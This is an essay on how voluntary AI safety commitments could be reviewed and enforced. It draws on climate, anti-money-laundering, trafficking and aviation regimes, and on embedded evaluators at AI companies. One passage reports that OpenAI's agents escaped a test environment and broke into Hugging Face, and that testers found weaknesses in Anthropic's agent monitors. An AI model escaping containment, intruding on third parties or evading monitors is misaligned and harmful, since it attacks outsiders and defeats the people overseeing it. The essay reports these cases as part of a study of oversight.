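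A bad review could affect a government more than an anonymous volunteer playing for small sums, because ministers face voters, journalists and the same foreign colleagues year after year. But the players could see exactly what everyone had paid, and AI reviewers don't have such clear information. If a review without penalties changes little even when the facts are clear, it may change less when a developer can dispute them. An AI review should at least record conduct separately from promises.

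The economist Bård Harstad models the pledging stage in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2023). Each country proposes only its own contribution, and the whole set takes effect only if every country accepts it. If any country refuses, they start again later. Every country loses something from delay, but none knows exactly how much the others lose. A country that offers very little therefore risks another country refusing in order to wait for a better deal. This risk leads each country to offer somewhat more than pure self-interest would suggest.

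The pressure is fairly weak, so Harstad predicts smaller contributions than in a negotiation like the one that produced the Kyoto Protocol, where countries bargained over everyone's emissions cuts together. But an undemanding agreement is easier to join, so he predicts that more countries will take part.

A simplified version with 12 identical countries shows how these effects can work against each other. Each unit of effort gives every country a benefit of 1, and making *x* units costs a country *x*² ÷ 2. Without an agreement, each country would choose 1 unit. If *m* countries join an agreement and each weights other members' benefits at *w* times its own, each member chooses 1 + *w*(*m* − 1) units. In a joint negotiation, *w* is 1. Suppose that under pledge and review it is only a quarter.

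| | Joint negotiation | Pledge and review |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per member if all 12 joined | 12 | 3.75 |
| Largest membership that no country would gain by leaving | 3 | 9 |
| Effort per member at that size | 3 | 3 |
| Total effort, including non-members | 18 | 30 |

The third country in the joint agreement has a benefit of 18 and a cost of 4.5, for a net benefit of 13.5. If it left, the other two would each cut their effort to 2, total effort would fall to 14, and the country's cost would fall to 0.5. Its net benefit would still be 13.5, so it gains nothing by leaving. A fourth member would gain by leaving. In general, the largest stable membership is 1 + 2 ÷ *w*, so more countries can join when the weight is smaller. With these numbers, the weaker agreement achieves more in total. Different costs or benefits could reverse this result, as could the withdrawal of a single member as important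 as the United States.

Harstad's mechanism works only if participants can refuse one another's offers. At the Seoul AI summit, no company could reject a rival's safety framework as too weak. In the simplified version, this sets *w* to zero, so each company does only what it would have done alone. A joint pledge among a few developers could restore some pressure if each signed only after reading what the others had promised.

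### Scoring the White House commitments

Fifteen companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The government set up no procedure for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks this using public documents.

The companies' eight commitments covered attacks by testers before release, information sharing, the security of model weights, rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, the labelling of AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social risks, and work on large social problems. Wang and colleagues divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to show that it had done what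 the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

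The weakest area was the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. One passage of the results gives 22.9%, but the individual company scores fit the lower figure. Eleven companies scored zero. The top three, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, each earned two of the three available points.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence, so the company may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to describe in detail how they protect their weights, since that would help a thief. A company with excellent security and no public documents would score lower than one with mediocre security and a well-written policy. Still, at least one company satisfied each of the three security indicators, which suggests that the others could reveal more.

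The rubric could also be too generous. Labelling of AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92%, partly because the indicators concern sound and images and several companies made no models that produce either. The average for the eight companies with such models was 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta earned the point on protecting children for its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

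It is hard to tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff for evidence, so the head start can't explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments. If so, a high score would partly measure how closely the White House commitments matched what leading developers already did.

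Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and how it differed from what they would have done without the commitment. Nobody can verify that difference directly, but a company that had to name a concrete change would find it harder to present an old practice as new.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Some of the evidence that a serious review needs will never appear in public documents, so several companies have now promised to give outsiders access. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*, September 2026). According to NDTV Profit (September 2026), the accord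 is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

An auditor typically compares what a company does with what its rules require. This can reveal that staff skipped a test or ignored a warning. But a company can pass by following weak rules, so an audit against a developer's own safety framework would not reveal gaps in the framework. How much the accord's auditors can achieve will depend on who chooses them, what they may inspect and whether anyone outside the company reads their conclusions. Illinois law goes further, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the state's rules on safety frameworks and related duties.

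Embedded evaluators look for problems that no rule anticipated. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators have similar access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as its own employees, usually while working in its offices. Regulators have long placed inspectors inside nuclear plants and banks, but AI evaluators have mostly tested models from outside, with the same kind of access as customers. They could not see how a company monitors the AI agents that work for its own staff.

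METR has carried out two pilots. In March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

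The second pilot also showed the limits of reviewing by invitation. The evaluators could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, whatever its competitors do. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators similar access. Neither promise is worth much until the companies settle the details, and Charnock and colleagues make recommendations on most of them:

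- Access. Evaluators should see whatever employees doing comparable work can see. A company that refuses a request should explain why.
- Writing. The evaluators should write a detailed public report at least once a quarter and keep editorial control of it.
- Blocking. The company may remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. The evaluators should say if a removal affects their conclusions.
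- Response. A named senior employee should be accountable for dealing with the findings, and serious unresolved concerns should go to the board or a similar body. The company should publish which recommendations it will adopt.

These terms would address the questions about evidence, authorship and blocking better than those of any other AI review so far. Companies reasonably object that visitors may come across trade secrets or evidence of legal violations, and that helping them takes up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting, supervision and a waiting period before an evaluator can work for a competitor.

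The evaluators' independence may be harder to protect. An organisation that spends months in a company's offices depends on the company's goodwill to stay there, and its staff may come to see problems as the company does. Rotating the evaluators between companies would help, as would a contract that the company cannot end over a report it dislikes.

### What the UN bodies can review

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report, which the resolution requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and other groups discuss that report and share experience. The resolution scheduled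 the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

The panel may review published evidence on almost any civilian use of AI. It could assess whether safeguards generally work less well in some languages, or whether standard tests predict harm in ordinary use. It can't review military AI or tell governments which policies to adopt. The resolution also doesn't allow it to demand a company's data, test an unreleased model or judge whether a particular country or developer has kept a promise. The Dialogue can discuss failures to keep promises but has no procedure for establishing them.

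The two bodies could therefore work somewhat like the climate regime's global stocktake, with the panel describing how the field as a whole is doing and governments responding to its findings. Governments would still need evaluators with access to the companies to find out who was responsible.

### How often to review

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of task AI models can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows about eightfold in a year, which makes the review intervals that international bodies normally use look very long.

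| Time between reviews | Example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Reports that Charnock and colleagues want from embedded evaluators | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | OECD tax review, HAIP reports | 8 times |
| 3 years | Updates of ICAO action plans | 512 times |
| 5 years | Paris Agreement pledges | 32,768 times |

If the best model could complete one-hour tasks at the first review and the trend continued, its successors would manage eight-hour tasks a year later and 512-hour tasks, or about 13 weeks of full-time work, after three years. The three-year figure is not a literal forecast, because the trend may slow and METR already considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Longer tasks aren't dangerous in themselves, but a safeguard that suited a model limited to one-hour tasks may well be inadequate for one that can work unsupervised for weeks.

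Reviews also take time to write, which adds to the problem. Wang and colleagues collected evidence until the end of 2024 and published in August 2025. Over those roughly eight months, task length would have grown fourfold. The OECD allows roughly a year from starting a tax review to submitting it, which is fine for laws that may stay in force for decades.

Calendar reviews still have advantages. Reviewers can examine every developer on the same date and ask the same questions, which makes comparison easier. Developers can't postpone the review by disputing whether something important has happened. But if reviews take place every January, a model released in February and replaced in November will never be on sale during one. Developers also know the date in advance, so they can have everything in order for the review.

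A review triggered by a release covers the model people are about to use. But developers use models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so a review tied to public release would not have covered them. The trigger should therefore include the first substantial internal use. The rule also needs to define a new model. One option is to require a full review whenever a model scores a set margin above the last one reviewed, and only a brief check otherwise. Developers' own test results could trigger the full review, with occasional spot checks of their accuracy.

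Incident reviews focus effort where something has already gone wrong, so they cannot prevent the first failure. They also depend on someone recognising the incident and its cause. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026). If developers alone could start reviews, none would have begun before 20 July. Victims and outside evaluators should be able to start them too, which would also make developers less tempted to classify a serious failure as minor.

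Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Where that isn't yet possible, they accept periodic reviews with follow-up after particular events, but only as a temporary solution. In an international regime, an annual review on the OECD model could compare all participants on simple questions of fact, while embedded evaluators and release tests could assess changes between reviews.

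There may not be enough qualified people to carry out these reviews. METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks, and the team at OpenAI could not read all the evidence itself. If each of the nine companies that signed the Paris Declaration hosted four evaluators all year, the regime would need 36 evaluators, not counting anyone needed to investigate incidents. Many qualified people already work for the companies under review.

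## What happens when a participant falls short

The reviewers found Norland's rinse-water plant half built, and the Lake Commission must decide how to respond. It could send an expert and a loan to help Norland finish the plant, or it could penalize the delay, perhaps by asking shops in the other five countries to stop stocking Norland's beer. The better choice depends on why the plant is late. Scholars of international agreements have argued since the early 1990s about why countries fall short. They mostly study treaties, but few treaties have strong enforcement either, so much of the argument carries over to non-binding targets.

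### Honest failures and easy promises

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states seldom break agreements on purpose. More often the rule is unclear, the government lacks the money or expertise to carry it out, or the change takes longer than critics allow. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, as required. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that didn't know how to collect the data. Punishing them would not have produced the figures. On this view, an international body should clarify its rules, offer technical help and talk to members that fall behind.

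Chayes and Chayes treat the claim that states generally comply as a useful working assumption, and admit that nobody can prove it. They also warn that an agreement can fail even when its members comply. Members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually high but doubt that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member comparing orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. States likewise choose what to commit to, and they tend to avoid agreements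 they expect to break.

The missing information is the depth of cooperation, which Downs and colleagues define as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth differs from additionality, which concerns what a target achieves. Both superpowers kept to the SALT II limits, but those limits allowed their nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%. Compliance with such limits is weak evidence of how states would treat stricter ones.

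A model of two countries with 100% tariffs shows why harder promises need more enforcement. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps its word. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In Downs and colleagues' example, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut. A cut of about 37% requires a threat to retaliate forever, and no threat of this kind can sustain a deeper cut.

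### Telling the explanations apart

A high compliance rate fits both accounts, so it can't settle the argument. Other observations would be more useful.

| What to look at | If most failures are honest | If participants choose to fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer rules and technical help | Performance improves | Performance hardly changes |
| Rich participants with plenty of expertise | They rarely miss targets | They miss targets that are costly to meet |
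| More demanding targets | Mainly the weaker participants fall behind | Capable participants fall behind too, unless penalties also rise |
| A higher cost for missing the target | Performance hardly changes | Performance improves |

The history of oil pollution at sea provides some evidence for both checkable rules and penalties. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge, but ships discharged three to thirty times the legal amount. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks, which keep seawater away from the oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. Inspectors could see a tank far more easily than they could catch a ship discharging oil at night, which supports the case for clear, checkable rules. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost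 its operator about $20,000 a day. The two changes came together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

Naval limits between the world wars better fit the view that states break limits deliberately. The United States, Japan and Italy all exceeded tonnage limits they understood. Trade rules also developed as Downs and colleagues would predict. As the rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments replaced a system in which the losing party could veto a ruling with one that authorises sanctions unless every member objects. This doesn't prove that stronger enforcement made the more demanding rules possible, because governments that wanted open trade may have wanted both. Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

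Both kinds of failure probably occur in AI. A small company that leaves half of its first HAIP report blank may need help with the form. The companies that agreed at Seoul to publish a safety framework and never did almost certainly could have written one. Anthropic cited its competitors as a reason for dropping its pledge to pause, which is almost exactly the problem in the tariff model.

### Published ratings

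Publicity takes fewer resources than other ways of putting pressure on a participant. The best evidence that ratings can work comes from efforts against human trafficking. Since 2001 the US State Department has graded governments on these efforts in an annual report. Tier 1 is the best grade and Tier 3 the worst. In 2004 the department added a watch list just above Tier 3.

Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, recorded when countries made all forms of trafficking a crime between 2000 and 2011. They used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a country is to pass such a law in a given year if it hasn't already done so. They adjusted for factors such as civil liberties, the share of women in parliament, laws in neighbouring countries and ratification of the UN's trafficking protocol. Countries included in the US Trafficking in Persons Report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely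 to pass the law as countries outside it. If a country outside the report had a 4% chance of passing the law in a year, a similar country in it would have had a chance of about 15%.

| Grade | Likelihood of passing the law in a given year, compared with countries not in the report |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

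The jump between Tier 2 and the watch list suggests that governments care most about falling below a visible line. A country's first fall below that line was associated with twice the chance that it would act three years later. American aid had little effect by itself. Poor grades could threaten a country's aid after 2004, but they rarely led to sanctions.

Kelley and Simmons say their statistics can't establish causation definitively. They looked for signs that the State Department picked countries that were about to act anyway and found almost none. If anything, it tended to criticise more corrupt and repressive governments, which one would expect to resist reform. The study measured whether countries passed a new law, not whether trafficking fell, and this is a greater limitation for anyone copying the method. In the terms used for AI targets, the ratings seem to have helped countries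 meet a process target.

The State Department also has advantages that an AI rater would struggle to match. It has embassies almost everywhere to collect information, and few governments can ignore its opinion. Nearly everyone condemns trafficking, whereas people still disagree about how much risk an AI developer may take.

### Criticism from abroad

Ratings can also affect a government through its voters. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested this with survey experiments on national samples of Americans. Every participant read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and promised to cut emissions by 25%. The survey randomly varied how far the government kept the promise, whether foreign countries criticised it and which ones, and how the government replied. Participants then said whether they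 approved of the government's actions.

Foreign criticism increased public support for keeping the promise, but mainly when the government had partly kept it. It made little difference when the government had done everything it promised, or nothing at all. People already disapprove of a government that does nothing, so they learn little from the criticism. When a government has partly complied, they can see both sides, and criticism can change their minds. A government could reduce the damage by apologising and promising to do better, while defiance hardly helped. Democrats and independents responded more than Republicans. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries.

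Most leading AI developers would count as partial compliers, since they have published safety frameworks but left important promises vague. Criticism might therefore work better on them than on a company that never signed anything. But Tingley and Tomz measured opinions about an imagined situation in one country. Companies also have no voters, so for criticism to work, their customers and employees would have to care enough to leave, or at least to complain.

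People who work on climate policy have some faith in naming and shaming. UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* describes a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientists registered for UN climate conferences. Of these, 77% supported comparing countries' efforts this way, and 57% expected it to have a substantial effect. The respondents know the negotiations well, but they also have a professional interest in believing the Paris Agreement can work.

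### Help, money and access to markets

Technical help costs more than publicity but meets less resistance. Under the Montreal Protocol, richer countries went beyond advice and agreed to pay developing countries' additional costs of compliance. Chayes and Chayes describe the protocol as the first treaty to include significant financial assistance of this kind. For AI, an institute with experienced testers could lend staff and computing time to one without them. This would help more governments evaluate models, but it would not persuade a wealthy developer to delay a profitable release.

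Investors can punish a participant without any international body asking them to. Kelley and Simmons point out that credit rating agencies control little money, yet a bad rating can lead investors to move large amounts of capital. An AI rating would have a similar effect only if investors thought it helped predict profits. A poor safety score might predict lawsuits, but investors could also take it as a sign that the company would release its next model before its rivals.

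Insurers have a more direct interest in safety because they pay for accidents. They could charge less to a developer that lets outsiders test its models, or refuse to cover one that doesn't. But they need a record of past losses to set a sensible price, and the most serious AI accidents people worry about have never happened. No insurer could cover the full cost of a global catastrophe either, so this pressure would work best for common, moderately expensive failures.

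Governments and large companies can also refuse to buy from a participant that falls short. A health ministry might require any chatbot it buys to come from a developer with a current HAIP report and independent test results. The target would remain voluntary, but a developer that missed it would lose a contract. A government can go further and restrict access to its whole market. Downs and colleagues mention two laws that the United States has used to enforce international fishery and wildlife agreements. Only a country whose market others need can do this, and smaller countries may reasonably see it as bullying.

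### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to combat money laundering, is the best-known regime that turns voluntary recommendations into financial pressure. Its 40 recommendations include requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The recommendations are not treaty obligations, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them through the FATF or one of its regional partners.

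The FATF checks how well countries follow its 40 recommendations through mutual evaluation, a form of peer review. Officials and experts from other countries study a country's laws, visit it for about two weeks and draft a report, which the members discuss and publish. The report includes a grade for each recommendation and for each of 11 practical outcomes, such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money.

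A country with bad enough grades comes under closer review. In the round of evaluations that began in the mid-2010s, one trigger was scoring in the bottom two of four levels on at least 20 recommendations. The country normally had a year to improve. If it didn't make enough progress, it agreed to an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF put it on a public list of countries under increased monitoring, usually called the grey list. A country leaves the list after completing the plan and passing another visit. The FATF keeps a separate blacklist for the most serious cases, such as North Korea and Iran, and asks governments to take protective measures against them.

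The FATF can't fine anyone. The pressure on a grey-listed country comes from banks in other countries, which face heavy penalties from their own regulators if they handle dirty money. To protect themselves, these banks ask more questions about payments from the listed country, charge more, or drop customers there.

Some estimates of the damage are large. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund paper, examined 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 and found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of national output. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records of international bank payments and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. *Bank Secrecy in Offshore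 Centres and Capital Flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) found no general effect of blacklisting on international bank flows. The effect is hard to isolate because countries are often listed while they are having other troubles, and some places may attract money because of their secrecy. Listing probably does harm many countries, but the harm is much less certain than the 7.6% figure suggests.

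Being listed also seems to lead countries to change their laws. The FATF named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative between 2000 and 2001, and by late 2006 it had removed them all after they made reforms. Morse (2019) found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that listed countries were more likely than others to make financing terrorism a crime.

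Critics reply that governments learn to pass the evaluation without catching many criminals. The FATF's 2022 *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* gives them some support. It found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put the recommendations into their laws and institutions, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to take effective action. The FATF had added the 11 practical outcomes partly to discourage such box-ticking. They make the evaluation harder to game, but assessors must use more judgement to grade them.

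Unequal treatment is harder to fix. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification, and firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but it has never put the country on the grey list. Under the rules, one bad grade isn't enough for listing, so this wasn't necessarily favouritism. Still, banks could not easily stop dealing with the country that issues the dollar. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on countries with larger financial sectors and to give the poorest countries more time.

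### Who could do this to an AI developer?

An AI version of the grey list would need firms or governments that, like banks, suffer if they ignore it. The international testing network has technical experts but no mandate to list anyone. The OECD can remove a company from its public list of HAIP participants, which would embarrass the company but not cut it off from anything it needs.

Advanced chips are the most obvious thing to withhold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would certify countries' rules for frontier AI. Countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. Within each country, developers that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips to train a frontier model. Belfield argues that the supply chain is well suited to this, because many of its steps are each controlled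 by one to three companies. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Chip controls would put strong pressure on a country that has to import its chips. The United States would feel almost none of that pressure unless its government chose to restrict its own industry, because US companies design most of the leading chips and build many of the leading models. China is investing heavily in domestic chips, and each new restriction gives it another reason to do so. Belfield also acknowledges that the case for the plan would be weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites reduced the need for large concentrations of chips. Compute efficiency is improving so fast that a limit based on chips would need frequent revision.

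A developer is easier to penalize than its home government. The European Commission can impose fines under the AI Act and restrict a model's access to a market of about 450 million people. Cloud companies could refuse to host a model, and large customers could refuse to buy it. They would have a stronger reason to do so if courts held them partly responsible for harm caused by a model whose developer had failed a review. Companies could then act on the list through their contracts, much as banks act on the FATF's list.

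Rost judges accountability by whether outsiders can see what an organisation does, whether it has to justify itself to a competent body, and whether that body can impose consequences. He rates the US Food and Drug Administration's system for medical devices as strong on all three, since the agency can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host could provide the information and some of the pressure to justify decisions, but for now someone else would have to impose the consequences.

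### When voluntary terms become law

A voluntary promise can also have consequences if a legislature writes it into law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but describes these duties in fairly general terms. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to persuade the Commission in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

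Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Neither Google nor xAI signed the Paris Declaration. Two companies are weak evidence, but their choices are consistent with the idea that reluctant companies are more likely to sign a voluntary text when refusing would make it harder for them to satisfy the law.

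California made much of the Seoul text legally binding within about 16 months. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit.

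These laws correct one weakness of the Seoul commitments by letting a state sue a company that ignores its own framework. But another weakness remains, because the company still writes the framework. The California law also lets the company change it, provided it publishes the new version within 30 days and explains any important changes. These rules would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

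### Aviation's appointment with 2027

ICAO's members set the date in advance for mandatory participation in CORSIA, the offsetting scheme for international aviation that they agreed in 2016. CORSIA requires airlines to buy carbon credits when the sector's emissions rise above a baseline. It covers a route only if the countries at both ends take part, so competing airlines on the same route face the same rule. This also means that each new member can add more routes than the last. If 100 countries already take part, one more can add flights between itself and as many as 100 others.

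Countries could choose whether to join the scheme until the end of 2026. From 2027 it applies to every country with a large enough share of international traffic in 2018. The poorest countries, small islands and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer. According to the World Economic Forum's *The key takeaways from the latest international aviation assembly* (2025), the number of volunteers rose from 88 in 2021 to 130 by October 2025.

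Downs and colleagues would ask what those volunteers had agreed to do. Joining cost very little during the first three years, because air traffic was still recovering from the pandemic and emissions stayed below the 2019 baseline, so airlines had nothing to offset. China and India, where traffic is growing quickly, did not volunteer. The scheme will not be properly tested until 2027, when it is due to include countries that declined to join.

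The voluntary years were still useful. Airlines had to measure and report their emissions from 2019, even those based in countries that had not joined, and governments learned how to check the figures. ICAO could hardly have calculated anyone's offsets without that work.

Even "mandatory" rules bind countries only to a degree. ICAO can adopt technical rules by a vote of its members, but as Chayes and Chayes note, such arrangements often let a country opt out. ICAO also can't fine a country that refuses to apply CORSIA, so other governments would have to respond. The EU has kept the option of extending its carbon market to more international flights if it finds CORSIA too weak.

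### Do voluntary regimes delay binding ones?

CeSIA objected to the Paris Declaration partly on the grounds that voluntary principles take the place of enforceable rules. Politicians have limited time, and a signing ceremony lets them say they have dealt with the problem. Companies can then argue that legislators should wait to see whether the promises work. There is a precedent in the Mediterranean, where countries agreed on a plan against marine pollution by leaving out any meaningful limits on dumping. Downs and colleagues report that pollution then increased.

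Chayes and Chayes are more hopeful about loose first agreements, which may start more serious work on a problem even if critics call them the lowest common denominator. The ozone negotiations followed this pattern. Governments held their first conference in 1977, agreed a general convention in 1985, and signed the Montreal Protocol, with specific limits on chemicals, two years later. But the objection about easy promises may also apply here, because Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that the original protocol mostly wrote down cuts that polluters were already prepared to make.

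Voluntary commitments may also make the public more willing to accept costly policies. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) describes survey experiments in which Americans were much more supportive of emissions controls when they read that their government had joined the Paris Agreement. A government that has signed an AI declaration might likewise win support more easily for a law that carries it out, although nobody seems to have tested this.

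The American state laws are the best evidence that voluntary AI commitments did not block legislation. California acted soon after the Seoul summit, and its law draws on practices companies had already tried, which made it harder for them to call the requirements unworkable. But the commitments may have influenced how much the law demanded. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors. A year later he signed the weaker law, which mostly requires leading companies to do things they had already promised. The governor had other reasons for his veto, so the commitments don't fully explain it. Still, they seem to delay the harder duties more than legislation as a whole.

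The critics have a better case internationally. Three years after Bletchley, governments have added declarations but no binding limit on what a frontier developer may do, and the American position makes a treaty unlikely soon. Abandoning the voluntary texts would not change that position. But governments could copy the most useful feature of CORSIA by writing the next step into the voluntary agreement. For example, the Paris signatories might promise that from 2029 their national laws will require independent evaluation before release for any developer above a certain size, whether or not it signed the declaration. A company that wanted to delay binding rules would then have to argue against a date its government had already announced.

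## Why technical similarity between participants matters

CORSIA can apply one rule to every airline because a tonne of jet fuel produces about the same amount of CO2 in any engine. A single rule for AI developers would have to fit companies with different models, chips and customers. Similarity between participants' products and equipment might therefore explain why some voluntary targets succeed and others don't.

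### How similarity could help

When participants are technically similar, reviewers can apply one metric to all of them and see who is behind without a long argument about what each figure includes.

The best performer also shows what is feasible. If one brewery manages on 3.8 litres with ordinary bottle washers, the others can hardly call 4.0 impossible, since they can buy the same machines. Similarity makes excuses easier to check, too. If Norland blames its half-built rinse-water plant on a two-year wait for pumps, but a neighbour bought the same pumps in four months, the reviewers know to look for another cause. They would have much less evidence to check the excuse against if Norland ran the lake's only distillery.

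Climate negotiators seriously considered a similar argument before the 2009 Copenhagen summit, when several governments and policy analysts proposed sectoral agreements. Each would cover one industry, such as steel or cement, in all the main producing countries. Supporters expected common benchmarks to be easier to agree on within one industry. They also hoped companies would accept the cost of cutting emissions if their foreign competitors had to pay it too. From 2006 to 2011, seven governments tried a voluntary version, the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, which had separate task forces for aluminium, cement and steel.

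Critics replied that a separate target for each industry can waste money. If avoiding a tonne of CO2 costs $80 in a steel mill and $10 in a badly insulated office, a steel target directs money to the more expensive reduction first. An industry also knows its own costs better than governments do, so it may negotiate a target it expects to meet anyway.

### Chip factories and their gases

The semiconductor industry has set itself three voluntary targets for perfluorocompounds (PFCs) since 1999, which makes it a good test of the argument. Chip factories, or fabs, use these gases to etch circuits into silicon wafers and to clean their equipment. PFCs trap a lot of heat, and one of them, CF4, lasts about 50,000 years in the atmosphere. Between 10 and 80% of the gas passes through the manufacturing process unreacted, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Semiconductor Industry*,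 although manufacturers used to assume that most of it was consumed.

The EPA and American chipmakers began working on the problem together in 1996. *Benefits of Established Industrial Partnerships* (Fraust, 2002) lists the terms of their agreement. Each company would estimate its emissions every year, both in total and relative to production, and document its method. A third party would combine the figures. The agency would publicly recognise participating companies and encourage other governments to seek similar promises, since the American companies had foreign competitors.

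The World Semiconductor Council made the effort international in April 1999. Its members were the industry associations of the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies made more than 90% of the world's chips. They promised to cut total PFC emissions to at least 10% below the 1995 level by the end of 2010. EPA's *International Activities* calls this the first coordinated climate strategy by any industry. The agency expected that including manufacturers from both developed and developing countries would help spread the costs among all firms, which was also the main hope for sectoral agreements.

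Fraust notes that the goal applied to associations, not individual companies, so a company could lag if others in its region made up the difference. The council also agreed on common metrics and brought in the suppliers of equipment and chemicals.

Even these participants could not share one baseline. Korean and Taiwanese companies had used very little PFC in 1995, and a target 10% below that level would have left hardly any room for the modern factories they were building. Korea therefore used 1997 as its baseline, and Taiwan used the average of 1997 and 1999. The later baseline mattered a lot because emissions were rising quickly. Bartos, Lieberman and Burton estimate in *Estimating the Impact of Migration to Asian Foundry Production* that Taiwan's emissions grew from 0.29 million tonnes of carbon equivalent in 1995 to 1.05 million in 2000.

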